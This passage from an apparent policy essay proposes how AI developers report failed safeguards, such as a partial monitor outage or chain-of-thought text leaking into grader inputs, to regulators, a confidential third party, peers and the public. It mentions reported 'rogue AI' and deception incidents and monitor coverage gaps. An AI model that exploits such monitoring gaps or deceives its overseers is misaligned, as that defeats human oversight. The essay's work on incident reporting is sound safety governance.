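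| Confidential third party | A full technical account, including causes and the checks that failed to find the fault | Within 30 days of discovery for prompt notices; quarterly for other useful cases |
| Peer companies | A way to test for the same fault, and the repair | As soon as the test exists |
| Public | A dated correction of any false public claim, and yearly totals | After the repair, and normally no later than 90 days after discovery |

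Developers have to report urgent faults to the regulator first, because only it can require a repair, though it may lack the staff or authority to do so. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a duty to report doesn't create the ability to respond, and that governments should build both together. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, similarly worry that information will sit in a state agency with little power. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what developers tell them about internal use of their models. Arnold and Llerena want states to be able to share such reports with the federal government. They add that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European authorities share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

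A regulator's weakness justifies keeping the list of prompt notices short, but not eliminating it. Even an office without engineers can record a repair date and ask for proof when the date arrives, which is part of what GovAI recommends. It could hire outside auditors for the few cases that need technical judgement. Without them, it would probably fail to notice when a repair looks complete on paper but leaves the underlying cause in place.

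The confidential third party should be a body that cannot punish anyone. In the United States, NIST is a plausible host, since it sets standards without fining developers and already invites voluntary accounts of AI control incidents. The body would remove names from reports and look for patterns. The industry is so small that readers could easily guess the names, so the body might wait until it had similar cases from several companies and describe them together. That delay would be acceptable for a lesson about software updates, but dangerous if other companies already had the same fault.

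In those cases, developers need to warn their peers directly. The Forum has legal arrangements that let competitors exchange safety information without breaking competition law. According to its slides for a NIST workshop, it is not involved in mandatory reporting. It seems sensible to keep it that way, so that members can share a suspicion before they know whether it requires a notice. The third party could forward urgent warnings to developers outside the Forum.

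Other developers seldom need a full account of a weakness. "Search your grader inputs for text from the chain of thought, and read at least 300" would be enough for another company to start looking. Brief messages also limit the damage from a leak. While the monitor outage is still open, the notice to the regulator should state that a tenth of the traffic lacks its first monitor but not which tenth, so that anyone who stole the notice would learn that a gap existed but not how to use it. An inspector who needs to know which tenth can find out at the company's offices.

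Developers can usually wait to tell the public until they have repaired the safeguard, though not indefinitely. OpenAI's voluntary framework is a useful model for what a report should contain. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI's reports cover what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the problem. For a failed safeguard, a developer would also need to report how long the system was exposed and what protection remained.

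The framework is a weaker model for timing. OpenAI has promised to publish some cases before it has fully dealt with the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Early publication can help other researchers study a problem that has no quick solution, but it would be reckless when the problem is an open gap in a monitor. The framework also sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A 90-day limit would prevent an investigation from delaying a correction indefinitely. If the fault is still open by then, the company could publish the dates and the affected claim but withhold the technical details.

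Publishing a report, unlike sending it confidentially, lets people outside a chosen list of recipients ask questions about it. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the Hugging Face breach, many of the most useful questions came from academics, commentators and employees of rival companies, whom nobody had thought to list as recipients.

For a minor weakness, the correction can be very short. The company with the partial outage could add a line to its safety report: "From 3 March to 14 April, our first monitor skipped about a tenth of traffic, but our second monitor read it."
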